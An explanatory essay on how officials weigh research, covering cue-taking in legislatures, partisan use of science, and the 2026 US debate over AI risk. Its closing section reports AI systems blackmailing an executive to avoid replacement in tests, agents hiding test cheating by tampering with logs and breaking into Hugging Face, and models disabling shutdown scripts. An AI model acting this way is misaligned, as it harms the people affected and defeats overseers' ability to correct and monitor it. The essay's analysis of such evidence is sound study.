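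| Experiment | What officials received | Subject | What researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish tables | Raw counts for two invented providers | Public or private services | Whether officials read the table correctly |
| Lee | Established expert findings | Needle exchanges, modified food, rent control | Beliefs and policy preferences |
| Hjort and colleagues, beliefs | The result of a real study | Programmes for young children | Change in the expected effect |
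| Hjort and colleagues, letters | A talk and a printed summary | Tax reminders | Policy in use over a year later |
| Vivalt and Coville | Charts of invented results | School enrolment | Change in the expected effect |
| Zelizer | A private briefing and a short report | Veterans' bills | Cosponsorship and votes |

The task is probably an important part of the explanation. The Danish tables had a tempting wrong answer, and a councillor who liked that answer could stop there. A plain statement of the experts' conclusion requires no calculation and is hard to misread. Officials can still decide that the experts are wrong or that something else matters more, but Lee's results on preferences suggest that many didn't. Clear presentation may not always be enough, though, since some Americans misread unwelcome figures on the minimum wage even when the table gave percentages.

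The researchers also measured different things. In Denmark they compared people with opposite attitudes, while most of the optimistic findings concern the average official. If a finding moves officials who like it by 8 points and officials who dislike it by 4, officials follow the evidence by 6 points on average, but they are also biased. Lee and the Brazilian researchers looked for such differences, but these are harder to detect than an average shift. The Danish estimates compare the two ends of an attitude scale, where bias should be greatest, whereas a comparison of Democrats with Republicans includes many moderates.

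Officials' responses must also depend on how political the subject was, although that can't be the whole explanation. Tax reminders and veterans' bills had no opposing camps, so officials had little motive to misread the evidence. But Lee chose issues on which one party or the other had reason to dislike the findings, and officials still moved towards the evidence.

Officials in Brazil and in the state legislature got their evidence from sources that were unusually easy to trust. Mayors heard about tax letters at a convention run by their own association, and legislators were briefed by a caucus with members from both parties. Hjort and colleagues point out that officials might react differently to the same research from a think tank or the media. Trust in the source could explain why these officials acted on what they learned. A lack of trust can't explain why the Danish councillors misread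 their tables, because the figures were invented and the councillors only had to say what the figures showed.

Lee's survey makes low stakes seem a less likely cause of the Danish councillors' bias. On average, the officials in the survey didn't ignore the experts, even though they had nothing to lose by doing so, just as the councillors had nothing to lose by misreading an invented table.

Finally, officials in the experiments with optimistic results never had to defend their conclusions to an opponent, a requirement that made the Danish councillors' bias worse. The Brazilian officials gave their estimates privately, and Zelizer briefed legislators one at a time. Officials may well learn from research in a private meeting and then resist the same research in a council debate. If so, giving them the findings before the debate starts would help.

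## Following party leaders, colleagues and trusted sources

Legislators vote on most matters without a private briefing like the ones Zelizer gave. They often ask someone they trust how to vote, or watch how that person votes. Political scientists call this cue-taking. A cue is a signal from a trusted person or group about what to think, which an official uses instead of studying the matter herself. It may come from a party leader, a colleague, or a source outside the legislature, such as a business.

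### Choosing whom to follow

Box-Steffensmeier, Ryan and Sokhey (2015) report in *Examining Legislative Cue-Taking in the US Senate* that the Senate held 633 recorded votes and the House of Representatives held 1,187 in 1997 and 1998. They quote Tom Daschle, a former Senate Democratic leader, on senators who run in to vote with no idea what the vote is about. He says these senators check with their leader, then check again on a sheet listing the leader's recommendation, and still sometimes get it wrong.

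Fong, in *Expertise, Networks, and Interpersonal Influence in Congress*, lists the options of a legislator who must vote on a bill she knows little about. She can study the bill or ask her staff to, but none of them has much time. She can miss the vote, but that may look bad at the next election. If nearly everyone in her party agrees, she can vote with them, assuming that what suits most of them probably suits her. If the party is divided, she can look for a colleague who shares roughly the same goals and knows the subject, often because he sits on the committee that handles it. His vote is then a good guide to how she would vote if she knew as much as he does.

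The colleague has to be both informed and like-minded. Suppose he finds the vote that serves his own aims 90 per cent of the time, and the same vote would serve hers on 80 per cent of bills. If his mistakes have nothing to do with their disagreements, the chance that his vote is the right one for her is:

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

A legislator who would get only 60 per cent of votes right after a quick look at each bill does better by copying a colleague whose votes match her aims more often than that. But if their aims coincide on only half of all bills, his vote is no more useful to her than a coin toss, however much he knows.

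A cue can also win support for a bill without making the bill look any better. Zelizer uses a simple model in which a legislator dislikes both a bill's distance from her ideal policy and her own uncertainty about what the bill would do:

value of the bill = −(expected distance from her ideal)² − variance

Suppose a legislator's ideal policy is at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. If she thinks a bill could fall anywhere between 0.2 and 1, its expected position is 0.6 and its value to her is about −0.063, mostly because of uncertainty. If a colleague convinces her that the bill lies between 0.5 and 0.7, the expected position is still 0.6, but the value rises to about −0.013, which may be enough for her to vote yes. A confident colleague who knows nothing about the bill could have the same effect.

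### What members of Congress said

Much of the early evidence comes from interviews. Kingdon based *Congressmen's Voting Decisions* on a sample of House members in 1969 and fifteen issues on which they had to vote. Haston (1974), in *Book Reviews : Congressmen's Voting Decisions*, explains that Kingdon asked members why they had voted as they did as soon as possible after each vote, so they had little time to forget or revise their reasons. He compared the influence of constituents, fellow members, party and committee leaders, interest groups, the administration, staff, and the media. He found that party leaders mattered less than most people assumed and that many members waited for colleagues to vote before casting their own votes.

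Donald Matthews and James Stimson, who published interviews with House members in 1975, centred their model of "normal decision-making" on cue-taking. In the model, a member wants to cast the vote that best serves his goals but usually can't tell which vote that is, so he turns to colleagues who know more about the bill. The two expected party leaders and trusted experts to be among the important sources of cues.

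Party leaders' influence probably depends on the kind of vote. Box-Steffensmeier and colleagues argue that members can learn the party's position on heavily debated bills from a leader's vote, whereas on routine bills there may be no party position to follow. An aide to a Republican senator told them that on farm bills all the Republicans would come in asking how Conrad Burns had voted, because everyone knew he was the expert. Using television footage of 16 Senate votes, the researchers found that committee leaders and senior senators generally voted earlier than others, as they would have to if others were following their votes. This is only indirect evidence, since a senator may also vote early because she has made up her mind and wants to leave.

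Estimates of how often members take cues vary widely. In interviews summarised by Zelizer, cues were important to about 40 per cent of votes in Kingdon's study and 75 per cent in Matthews and Stimson's. But members may not know what influenced them, and a cue they consider important may only confirm what they would have done anyway. Friends also tend to vote alike because they have similar opinions and districts, even if neither influences the other.

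Fong studied members of Congress who joined a committee mid-session because somebody had died, resigned or moved. Their friends and opinions stayed the same, but they now had a reason to become experts on the committee's subject. Colleagues who had often cosponsored a new member's bills started to agree with him more often on bills from that committee. Using votes from 1979 to 2015, Fong estimates that such cue-taking accounts for between 5.4 and 31.5 per cent of all voting decisions. It also crossed party lines and persisted as hostility between the parties grew. This suggests that legislators aren't only obeying their party, since an expert from the other party has no power to punish them.

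### Briefing one legislator and watching another

About a year after the experiment in which Zelizer briefed state legislators on veterans' bills, a second experiment in the same legislature covered 81 legislators and another 16 bills. *Is Position-Taking Contagious?* (2019) uses both experiments to test whether briefing one legislator also changed what colleagues did.

Most of the legislators shared an office suite with one or two others, usually friends from nearby districts. Zelizer randomly chose which bills to brief each legislator on, so whether a legislator's officemate had been briefed on a particular bill was also random. If legislators who had not been briefed on a bill cosponsored it more often when an officemate had been, they were probably reacting to the officemate.

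The experiments produced 2,080 usable pairs of legislators and bills, excluding legislators who had an office to themselves. When no one in the office was briefed, legislators cosponsored 10.4 per cent of bills. The table gives the estimated increases in this rate, adjusted for differences between bills and between legislators.

| Who received a briefing on the bill | Increase in cosponsorship (percentage points) | Approximate margin of error |
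|---|---|---|
| Only the legislator | 4.5 | 3.7 |
| Only the officemate | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| Both | 11.8 | 5.7 |

Briefing a legislator's officemate was nearly 80 per cent as effective at persuading the legislator as briefing the legislator directly.

Zelizer (2019), in *When one state legislator changes their position expect others to follow*, adds that the officemates reacted late. Legislators received their briefings between the fifth and eighth weeks of a session of about fourteen weeks. Their cosponsorship began to rise around week eight or nine, but their officemates' cosponsorship did not rise until week ten or even twelve. The effect on officemates appeared only for bills that reached the floor, at 8.6 points, compared with 0.3 points for bills that died in committee. This fits Kingdon's account, in which members look for guidance only when they have to vote.

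The eight-in-ten figure is less certain than it sounds, because it is the ratio of two rough estimates. *Supplementary Materials for "Is Position-Taking Contagious?"* (Zelizer, 2018) also reports each experiment separately. The estimated effect of an officemate's briefing was exactly zero in the first experiment and 6.4 points in the second. Without the adjustments, the second estimate would have been 18 points, because the bills in the briefings happened to include many popular ones. Both estimates are imprecise, so the experiments aren't clearly inconsistent, but all the evidence of cue-taking comes from the second. The large effect of briefing both officemates comes entirely from the first, because Zelizer never briefed two people in an office on the same bill in the second.

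If briefings work, they should also work on legislators who worked alone. The estimated effect on this group was only 1.1 points, but the group was so small that the margin of error was about 9 points, so the result is weak evidence either way.

Other researchers have looked for influence between legislators and found little. Jon Rogowski and Betsy Sinclair used the random assignment of office space in Congress to test whether neighbours influence each other's votes, and Alexander Coppock looked for information spreading between state legislators with similar views. Zelizer suggests that legislators may take cues from friends but not from colleagues who merely work nearby. The officemates in Zelizer's experiments had mostly chosen each other, so the influence found there may come more from friendship than from sharing an office.

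They also don't show whether the officemates discussed the report. A legislator who had read it might have explained it to her friend, or he might only have seen her name on the bill and added his own. The evidence would have reached him only in the first case.

### When ten colleagues supply one judgment

Zelizer recounts a prank by Tom Moore, a member of the Texas House of Representatives. In 1971 Moore proposed a resolution honouring Albert DeSalvo, better known as the Boston Strangler, for his work in "population control and applied psychology". The House passed it unanimously and without debate. Members presumably all assumed that someone else had checked the resolution, so none of them made an informed judgment in voting for it.

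A more common problem is that many people repeat one judgment. Suppose a legislator thinks a bill is as likely as not to cut costs, and ten colleagues tell her that it will. If each has studied the bill separately and is right 70 per cent of the time, Bayes' rule multiplies her odds by 7/3 for each colleague, so she should end up at about 4,800 to 1 in favour. If all ten are repeating their leader, who is right 70 per cent of the time, her odds should be only 7 to 3, however many colleagues she hears it from.

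Partial copying does a lot of damage too. If ten people estimate what a bill will cost, and their errors have a correlation of r with each other, averaging their estimates is as good as averaging this number of independent ones:

effective number of estimates = 10 / (1 + 9r)

If the errors in ten legislators' estimates have a pairwise correlation of 0.1, the ten estimates are worth about 5.3 independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, they are worth only 1.8. Ten legislators who all read the same party memo would have correlated errors even if they didn't copy each other.

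Voting with a broad consensus is safest when people reached it separately, which is hard to see from outside. Fong's main calculation assumes that members who take a cue don't pass it on to others. If they do, Fong's method would tend to underestimate cue-taking, and legislators would have even more trouble telling how many colleagues had looked at the bill. It is useful for a legislator to ask how a colleague reached his view. A member who usually follows the leader but breaks with him this time may also deserve more attention than those who still follow him, because she probably has a reason.

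Copying a single informed person can still be sensible. A leader who has good staff and shares the legislator's goals may be right more often than the legislator would be alone. The shortcut fails when the legislator treats one leader's opinion as the independent judgment of many people, when the leader hasn't studied the subject, or when their goals differ. For example, a leader may care more about keeping the party together than about whether a road scheme works, and may not say so.

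### When a leader's position makes evidence unwelcome

Cue-taking is distinct from motivated reasoning. A legislator who asks the farming expert how to vote may only want the right answer, and she would be equally happy to hear yes or no. If the expert later changes his mind, so will she. A motivated reasoner would hope for a particular answer. The two legislators can look the same because both may repeat the party's position despite a report that contradicts it, though the cue-taker may not have read the report.

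Cue-taking can also lead to motivated reasoning by giving a politician a conclusion to defend. A councillor who has never thought about road maintenance has no prior attitude for evidence about roads to contradict. Then her party leader announces that the council's own workers do a better job than private contractors. She trusts him and says the same at a public meeting. When a report in favour of the contractors arrives a month later, agreeing with it would mean contradicting both her leader and herself.

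Suppose the leader is right about such things 70 per cent of the time. After hearing him, the councillor should be 70 per cent sure that the council's workers are better. An equally reliable study then finds the opposite. If the leader and the study are independent, they cancel out, and she should go back to 50 per cent. If she dismisses the study because her leader disagrees with it, she stays at 70 per cent. She has counted his opinion twice, once as evidence about roads and once as a reason to ignore other evidence.

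Some evidence suggests that a party cue alone isn't enough to bias how people read evidence. Little and Nunnari found that telling Americans which party's supporters backed a ballot proposition didn't distort how they read the information that followed, but giving them a side to argue did. A leader's position may therefore bias officials mainly once they have to defend it, which they have to do much more often than the people in that experiment.

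### Which research each party cites

Officials and their staff also choose which research to rely on. *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy* (Furnas, LaPira and Wang, *Science*, April 2025) matched American policy documents with the scientific papers they cite. The documents included 49,345 reports and hearing records from congressional committees and 191,118 documents from 121 think tanks with a clear political leaning. Together they contained 424,199 references to science.

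Documents from committees under Democratic control were nearly 1.8 times more likely to cite at least one scientific paper than documents from committees under Republican control. Left-leaning think tanks were more than five times as likely to do so as right-leaning ones. When a committee passed from Republican to Democratic control, it cited an average of 196 more papers over the following two-year Congress. Subject area is unlikely to explain the increase, because the committee dealt with broadly the same subjects before and after.

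The parties also cited different papers. Only 5 or 6 per cent of the cited papers appeared in documents from both sides, but this figure is misleading on its own because most papers are too obscure to be cited in more than one document. Furnas and colleagues therefore calculated how much overlap to expect if party made no difference, and looked separately at papers with at least two citations.

| Papers with at least two citations in policy documents | Cited by both sides (%) | Expected if party made no difference (%) |
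|---|---|---|
| Congressional committees | 31.1 | 58.7 |
| Think tanks | 20.5 | 50.6 |

In Congress, the overlap reached the expected level only for papers with 14 or more citations, a tiny fraction of the total. A 2026 follow-up found that research cited by both parties is more common in economics than on subjects such as race or gender, according to Northwestern University's *Northwestern study finds bipartisan cited science is rarely used by policymakers*.

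The overlap was just as low when Furnas and colleagues compared documents with nearly identical titles, which suggests that the parties don't cite different papers only because they work on different problems. One pair of documents, on the minimum wage, came from the left-leaning Urban Institute and the right-leaning Employment Policies Institute. Of the 62 papers they cited, only one appeared in both. The Urban Institute cited work on how a higher minimum wage affects the distribution of income, while the Employment Policies Institute cited almost entirely work on jobs and the supply of labour.

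The think tanks' behavior looks a lot like that of the Danish councillors who changed their minds about whether test scores or well-being mattered more. Each think tank could report its evidence correctly and still reach the conclusion it preferred, because each looked at a different effect of the same policy. This doesn't prove bias, since one side may care more about poverty and the other more about employment, whatever the research says. The think tanks' subjects also weren't assigned at random, unlike the labels in the Danish study.

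Citations are also an imperfect sign of what officials read or believe. Hearing records include written statements by witnesses, so some citations reflect whom a committee invited more than what its members know. A party may also cite a paper only because it supports a decision the party has already made. The researchers acknowledge that scientists lean towards the Democrats and may study questions that interest Democrats, which would give that party more to cite. In a test they describe as preliminary, they found no sign that Republicans relied more on witnesses who were not researchers.

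Trust may be part of the explanation. Furnas and colleagues surveyed about 3,500 people who work in or around American government, including congressional staff, lobbyists, judges and state and local officials. Among Democrats, 96 per cent at least partly trusted scientists to produce unbiased and accurate knowledge and 44 per cent trusted them completely, compared with 64 and 10 per cent of Republicans. In both parties, respondents trusted scientists more than their party's voters did. Distrust could lead a committee to ignore research, but repeated unwelcome findings could also make a committee distrustful, and one survey can't show which came first.

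### The same advice from a friend or an opponent

To measure the effect of trust directly, researchers have to keep the advice the same and change who gives it. García-Hombrados, Jansen and colleagues did this in a nationwide experiment with local policymakers, published in the American Economic Review. They chose a cheap, effective policy with no obvious political leaning and had think tanks and major newspapers from opposite sides of politics tell policymakers about it.

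Adoption was about 65 per cent higher among policymakers who heard about the policy from a sender who shared their ideology than among those who heard nothing. For example, if 12 in 100 local governments would have adopted the policy anyway, about 20 would have done so after hearing from such a sender. Hearing about it from a sender with the opposing ideology had no detectable effect. Think tanks and newspapers were equally effective when they shared the policymakers' ideology.

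Policymakers didn't seem to avoid information from opponents, since ideology made no difference to whether they looked at it. But in a later online experiment, people were more inclined to believe the policy worked when the sender was on their side. This suggests that they read the other side's message and discounted it.

The result supports the suspicion that Brazilian mayors acted on the research about tax letters partly because they heard about it at their own association's convention. The policy itself is unlikely to explain the result, since neither side had a reason to dislike it. But some of the discounting may be reasonable if the sender has exaggerated before. A mayor who believes the report may also not want to be seen taking an opponent's advice, which is a political concern rather than a problem with how he reads evidence.

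A similar field experiment, described in PoliSciData's *Legislators' Interest in Policy Varies by Party Endorsement*, randomly varied whether American local representatives heard that their own party, the other party or both had endorsed a policy initiative. Their interest depended on which endorsement they heard about. One lesson for anyone trying to get research to officials is to find messengers from more than one party.

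### Constituents who disagree, and constituents who follow

Officials also listen selectively to their constituents. In *How Politicians Discount the Opinions of Constituents with Whom They Disagree* (2016), Butler and Dynes report two survey experiments in which state and local politicians assumed that constituents with opposing views knew less about the issue. They did this whether or not the issue had long divided the parties.

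An official could offer a limited defence of assuming that constituents who disagree with her are less informed. Suppose half her constituents are well informed, 70 per cent of the informed ones share her view, and the uninformed ones split evenly. Then a constituent who agrees with her has a 58 per cent chance of being informed, and one who disagrees has a 38 per cent chance. But the calculation assumes that informed people tend to agree with her, and listening to them might show whether that is true. The defence is also much less convincing when the disagreement is about values, since a parent can want a smaller school without having misunderstood anything.

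In a third experiment, on voters, Butler and Dynes found that taking a position and explaining it made people discount opposing views even more. This extra discounting is harder to defend as reasonable inference, because explaining your own opinion gives you no new information about how much other people know. Butler and Dynes conclude that the job of a representative makes the bias worse. Their evidence for this comes from voters rather than representatives, but it agrees with the Danish experiment in which having to give reasons made councillors more biased.

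Voters in turn take cues from politicians. In *Follow the Leader?* (2012), the political scientist Gabriel Lenz used repeated surveys of the same people to see whether their opinions or their choice of candidate changed first. When voters learned where a politician they supported stood on an issue, they usually adopted that position and rarely switched to a politician who already agreed with them.

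In a 2017 experiment, Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope told some Americans that Donald Trump supported the liberal version of a policy and told others that he supported the conservative version. Both statements were true, because Trump had taken both positions at various times on each of the policies they used. Many Republicans moved towards whichever version they heard he favoured, even when it was liberal. Some may only have been showing loyalty rather than changing their views, but politicians still see such survey answers reported as public opinion.

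Ordinary legislators can have this effect too. *The Causal Effects of Elite Position-Taking on Voter Attitudes*, by Broockman and Butler, reports field experiments in which American state legislators sent constituents letters stating their positions on issues. Constituents often came to agree, even when the letter gave hardly any reasons, and those who had disagreed didn't think worse of their legislator.

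An official who follows her party leader may take less electoral risk than she expects. If she tells her constituents where she stands, some will adopt the leader's view from her, and others will already have heard it from the leader. When she next asks for opinions in her district, these constituents' agreement will look like independent support for her decision. If she also assumes that those who still disagree are badly informed, she has little reason to go back and read the report.

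## Party loyalty and findings of AI deception and self-preservation

In September 2026, American politicians had to respond to warnings that AI systems might escape human control, and President Donald Trump told them the danger was a hoax. Many had no settled views on how AI systems behave before a party leader took a side, but they did have views on regulation, technology companies and China. Those views made the evidence welcome to some and unwelcome to others before they had looked at it.

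### What officials have been shown

Politicians tend to discuss findings of AI deception and self-preservation together. Deception means that an AI system misleads its users, developers or evaluators, in a test or in a real incident. Self-preservation means that it acts to stop people from shutting it down, replacing it or changing it.

The best-known finding of AI self-preservation comes from *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), a study by the AI company Anthropic. Its researchers gave 16 models from several companies access to the email of an invented firm. The emails showed that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace the model that afternoon. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair in 96 per cent of runs, and several competitors' models did so in about 80 per cent.

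Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, studies "scheming", which its chief executive, Hobbhahn (2026), defines in *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* as models knowingly deceiving humans to pursue their own goals while concealing their abilities and intentions. In 2024 Apollo reported that five of the six leading models it tested had schemed in at least one of its scenarios. A year later, working with OpenAI, it found that special training cut hidden rule-breaking by one model from 13 per cent of test runs to 0.4 per cent. The trained model also noted more often that it was probably in a test, so it may have behaved better partly because it suspected it was being tested.

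The 2026 findings differed because the victims were real companies. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports how Chris Painter, president of the non-profit evaluator METR, described the largest incident to senators. OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) in a test of their hacking skills. Roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, and about 700 took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents had found ways to cheat on the test and then spent days trying to hide it, partly by interfering with logs. Painter called the break-in an offshoot of that larger effort.

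The concealment is evidence of deception, but the break-in alone is not, since a system can enter a computer without permission and without misleading anyone. Neither is clear evidence of self-preservation. Anthropic's models also entered outside systems during tests in which the company had told them that everything was simulated. In its own September assessment, Anthropic attributed this to recklessness and found no attempt at concealment. A politician who calls all of this "rogue AI" is combining evidence of several different problems.

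### Why the findings are easy to read either way

The tables shown to the Danish councillors had a right answer, but an official who reads about the blackmail tests can get every number right and still have a lot of freedom in deciding what the results mean.

Anthropic's researchers staged the scenario, deliberately leaving the model few ways to avoid replacement other than blackmail, and said they knew of no such case in real use. The blackmail rate also depended heavily on the details, so an official could truthfully quote very different figures. The rate fell from 96 per cent to 37 per cent when the researchers added an instruction not to endanger people or exploit personal information. In another version, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55 per cent of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in about 7 per cent of those in which it stated that it was in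 a test.

None of them tells her how often the behaviour would occur outside the laboratory. A rough formula is:

expected incidents = number of tasks × share of tasks that resemble the test × rate in the test

Suppose people give AI agents 100 million tasks a day, and 96 per cent of the tasks that resemble the test lead to an incident. If one task in 10 million resembles the test, there would be about ten incidents a day. If one in 10 billion does, there would be one every three or four months. The experiment measures only the 96 per cent rate, so an official can make the danger look large or small by changing her assumption about either of the other numbers, without disputing the findings.

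The table gives some of the arguments available to each side. None is absurd.

| Feature of the evidence | What a supporter of stricter rules can argue | What an opponent can argue |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers staged the blackmail scenario | Engineers always stage rare failures to study them | No real office would offer a model so few options |
| An instruction cut the rate from 96 to 37 per cent | The model still blackmailed in over a third of runs | One short instruction removed most of the problem |
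| The model behaved better when it said it was in a test | Tests understate the danger | A model's remarks about what is real prove little |
| Agents broke into Hugging Face during a test | The damage was real and outside the test | Better security around the test would have prevented it |

Bias would show in how people choose among these arguments. Someone might dismiss laboratory results on the grounds that only real incidents matter, then dismiss a real incident because it began in a laboratory. Someone else might call a high rate proof of danger and a low rate proof that the model is hiding something. This would resemble what the Danish councillors did when they changed their minds about test scores and well-being.

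The most serious scientific criticism is about how the findings are interpreted. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute compare research on scheming with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes, which relied on striking anecdotes and generous interpretation. Summerfield and colleagues argue that studies of scheming often do the same, lack proper control conditions and don't define clearly what would count as scheming. They also object to describing a model as wanting or plotting something when a simpler explanation would do, for instance that the model might be continuing a story in the way its training text suggests.

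In 2025 the non-profit Palisade Research reported that some OpenAI models disabled a shutdown script to finish a set of maths problems. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the models did this because it was unclear which instruction took priority. When they specified that shutdown came first, the models stopped interfering. Palisade then ran further tests with clearer instructions and reported that some models, though not all, still interfered. Unclear instructions therefore seem to explain part of the original result, and it would be rash to attribute the rest to a wish to survive.

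Those who take the findings seriously can reply that harm doesn't depend on motive. Hugging Face suffered a break-in whatever the agents' reasons, and nobody had scripted them to hide their cheating. This is a good reply to the claim that the behaviour appears only in contrived scenes, but a weaker one to the criticism about what the behaviour means. Agents can hide cheating to score well on a test without caring about their own survival. An official could reasonably conclude that deception is well established and self-preservation much less so.

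Testing is also getting harder. In a 2025 interview with Wiblin, Hobbhahn argued that models were learning to recognise tests faster than researchers were improving the tests. If so, good results become less reassuring, but an official who dislikes regulation may suspect that no result would satisfy the testers. Researchers can best guard against that suspicion by saying in advance which results would reassure them.

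Finally, many of the sources have a financial stake. Anthropic and OpenAI sell the systems they warn about, and Apollo sells software for monitoring them, so an official may reasonably be suspicious.

Politicians sometimes encounter these findings in a form that doesn't help them evaluate the evidence. At a House hearing in June 2025, the Democrat Raja Krishnamoorthi played a clip from *The Matrix* in which the last humans fight an AI army (U.S. Congress, 2025). A film can illustrate what people fear, but someone who believes or rejects a finding because it resembles a film hasn't assessed the finding.

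### The split of September 2026

A prediction, rather than a test result, set off the September argument. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had just left Anthropic, posted that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Several current employees agreed. In *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, Solender (2026) reports that dozens of members of Congress soon called for urgent action. Most were Democrats, but a handful were Republicans, including Anna Paulina Luna, who wanted a special session.

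Not every Democrat was persuaded. The senior Democrat on one committee, speaking anonymously, thought Coxon was wrong and said that people who made such extreme predictions usually undermined their own credibility. The lawmaker still supported a new select committee on AI, reasoning that it would be a waste to have staff learn the subject when the committee could do so instead. The lawmaker was unusually open about planning to rely on cues from better-informed colleagues.

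In a 14 September post quoted in Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026), Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity a hoax and compared it with the investigations and impeachments he had faced. He also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever requested regulation that could bankrupt them. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reports that he presented himself as a sufficient guardrail.

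Trump's post concerned human extinction. It didn't mention the blackmail tests or deny that agents had entered Hugging Face. Someone could accept every finding and still think extinction very unlikely, so a politician's agreement or disagreement with Trump didn't necessarily show whether they accepted the test results.

House Speaker Mike Johnson defended the president by saying that Trump was calling only the claim that everyone would be dead in ten years a hoax. Johnson also suggested that the alarm was the kind of catastrophe warning that appears before an election. At a press conference described in Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), he said that companies could police themselves and that a moratorium would make America lose its lead over China.

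Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026) summarises interviews in which more than a dozen Republicans told the broadcaster MS NOW that they took the risks of AI seriously. Senator Thom Tillis said that the danger was real and that anybody telling the president otherwise should look at what Anthropic and other leading companies had seen. Senator John Kennedy described "the Terminator risk" that AI systems might become something like an independent species with values unlike ours. Representative Ralph Norman didn't regard the concerns as a hoax, and Representative Jeff Van Drew warned against being cavalier about them.

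Of these, only Tillis clearly pointed to evidence. The others may have had the incidents in mind, but a general remark that a risk is serious doesn't show how a politician interpreted a particular result.

The interviews also don't show what share of Republicans agreed. Congress had about 270 Republican members, and reporters don't question a random sample. Five days later the same outlet, Raw Story, published *'I'm not buying it'* (2026), in which Senators Ted Cruz, Rick Scott and Ted Budd suspected that the companies' warnings served the companies' own interests. A reader who saw only one of the two articles could easily get the wrong impression of the party.

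The party's leaders in Congress didn't all follow Trump either. John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, said that guardrails for the most advanced models "make sense to me" (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026, *Thune sees role for Congress on AI*). He was already working on a bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar.

### The blocked "kill switch" and the Hobbhahn hearing

On 16 September Kennedy asked the Senate to pass a bill by unanimous consent that would require companies to build an emergency off switch into their most powerful models. Under this procedure, the Senate can approve a bill without a recorded vote if nobody objects. Touchberry (2026), in *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul*, reports that Paul, a fellow Republican, blocked it. According to Anadolu Agency's *ABD Senatosunda "yapay zeka acil kapatma tuşu" yasa tasarısının oylanması talebi engellendi*,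 Paul argued that Congress might kill innovation if it rushed to act before anyone understood the technology.

Kennedy and Paul both seem to have accepted that people don't fully understand these systems. Kennedy concluded that the systems need an off switch, while Paul concluded that Congress should wait. Paul had opposed government regulation for many years, so he could have reached this position without following Trump or misreading the evidence. Because a single objection was enough to block the proposal, the result doesn't show what the other 98 senators thought.

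*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that by 29 September it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a joint bill before the election. A Republican objection then blocked a safety bill from the Democrat Mark Warner, as *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) reports. Meanwhile, Trump met AI executives at the White House and announced that they had signed a commitment to safety values, which he called "morally binding". The document recommended controls and audits. His announcement suggests that the word "hoax" was not a full statement of his beliefs.

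Hobbhahn testified the next day to a Senate subcommittee chaired by the Republican Josh Hawley, with Andy Kim as its senior Democrat. He called the recent incidents "our warning shots" and said that systems' capabilities were improving faster than researchers' tools for monitoring them. He recommended independent evaluation throughout a model's development, closer monitoring, and preserving people's ability to read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting.

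Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked how long it would be before AI systems communicated in a form humans could no longer clearly interpret. "Minus 12 months," Hobbhahn replied. Researchers had already seen an OpenAI model reason in language that wasn't entirely English and that they couldn't fully understand. He said another model could perhaps learn to translate it, but that seemed a brittle solution.

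The senators quoted by Liu and in Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) argued about how to respond but didn't dispute that the agents had broken in. Hawley wanted to make companies liable for reckless design. Democrats mostly wanted compulsory standards and reviews. The Republican Ashley Moody asked about incident reporting, while fellow Republicans Rick Scott and Joni Ernst stressed competition with China. Ernst said China wouldn't pause if America did.

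Members of both parties made the argument about China. Gary Peters, a Democrat, worried that slowing down would put the United States at a disadvantage if China set no similar limits. Gallego doubted that the Chinese government, which tightly controls the internet, would let AI agents operate freely. An official can accept everything Hobbhahn said and still put the race with China first. Another may use the race to avoid thinking about an unwelcome finding, and the two would probably say the same things at a hearing.

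### Three explanations, tested on both parties

Motivated reasoning would lead opponents of regulation to find fault with the evidence and supporters to accept it too easily. Johnson's position fits this pattern in one respect, because he trusted AI companies to police themselves but thought their employees' warnings were overstated. If the companies are honest enough to supervise themselves, their employees' fears probably deserve some weight.

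The same test applies to supporters of regulation. In *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch*, an August article on its website, Rep. Lieu's office (2026) used the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents to argue for an off switch. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, was also proposing one in a bill with the Republican Nathaniel Moran. But a switch helps only if someone notices the problem, and by Painter's account the agents spent days hiding what they were doing. This makes the incidents a stronger argument for monitoring than for a switch. A politician who has already proposed one bill may not look hard for evidence that a different one is needed.

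Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders that the incidents had "removed lingering doubts" about what agents could do to computer systems. They also wrote that industry-led evaluations weren't enough, although much of what they knew about the incidents came from the companies. These positions are fairly consistent, because a company's admission that its product broke into someone else's computers is more credible than its assurance that the product is safe. But both senators already supported a federal testing programme, so the letter can't show that the evidence changed their minds.

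Several politicians don't fit the pattern. Kennedy and Norman are conservatives from a party generally wary of regulation, yet both took the danger seriously. The anonymous Democrat rejected Coxon's prediction but still wanted Congress to get a better grip on AI. Motivated reasoning can still explain these cases if the politicians had other motives, such as dislike of large technology companies, but an explanation that can always add another motive is hard to test.

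The second explanation is that politicians follow their leader, and the dates help to test it. Johnson's comments on Tuesday 15 September repeated what he had said on CNN on Sunday 13 September, the day before Trump's post, so the post can't have caused his position. But he knew that Trump opposed restrictions on American AI companies, so he could have been following an earlier cue. The dates also count against the idea that Democrats became worried because Trump wasn't, since dozens of members had called for action by 11 September. Trump's post may still have made some of them more insistent.

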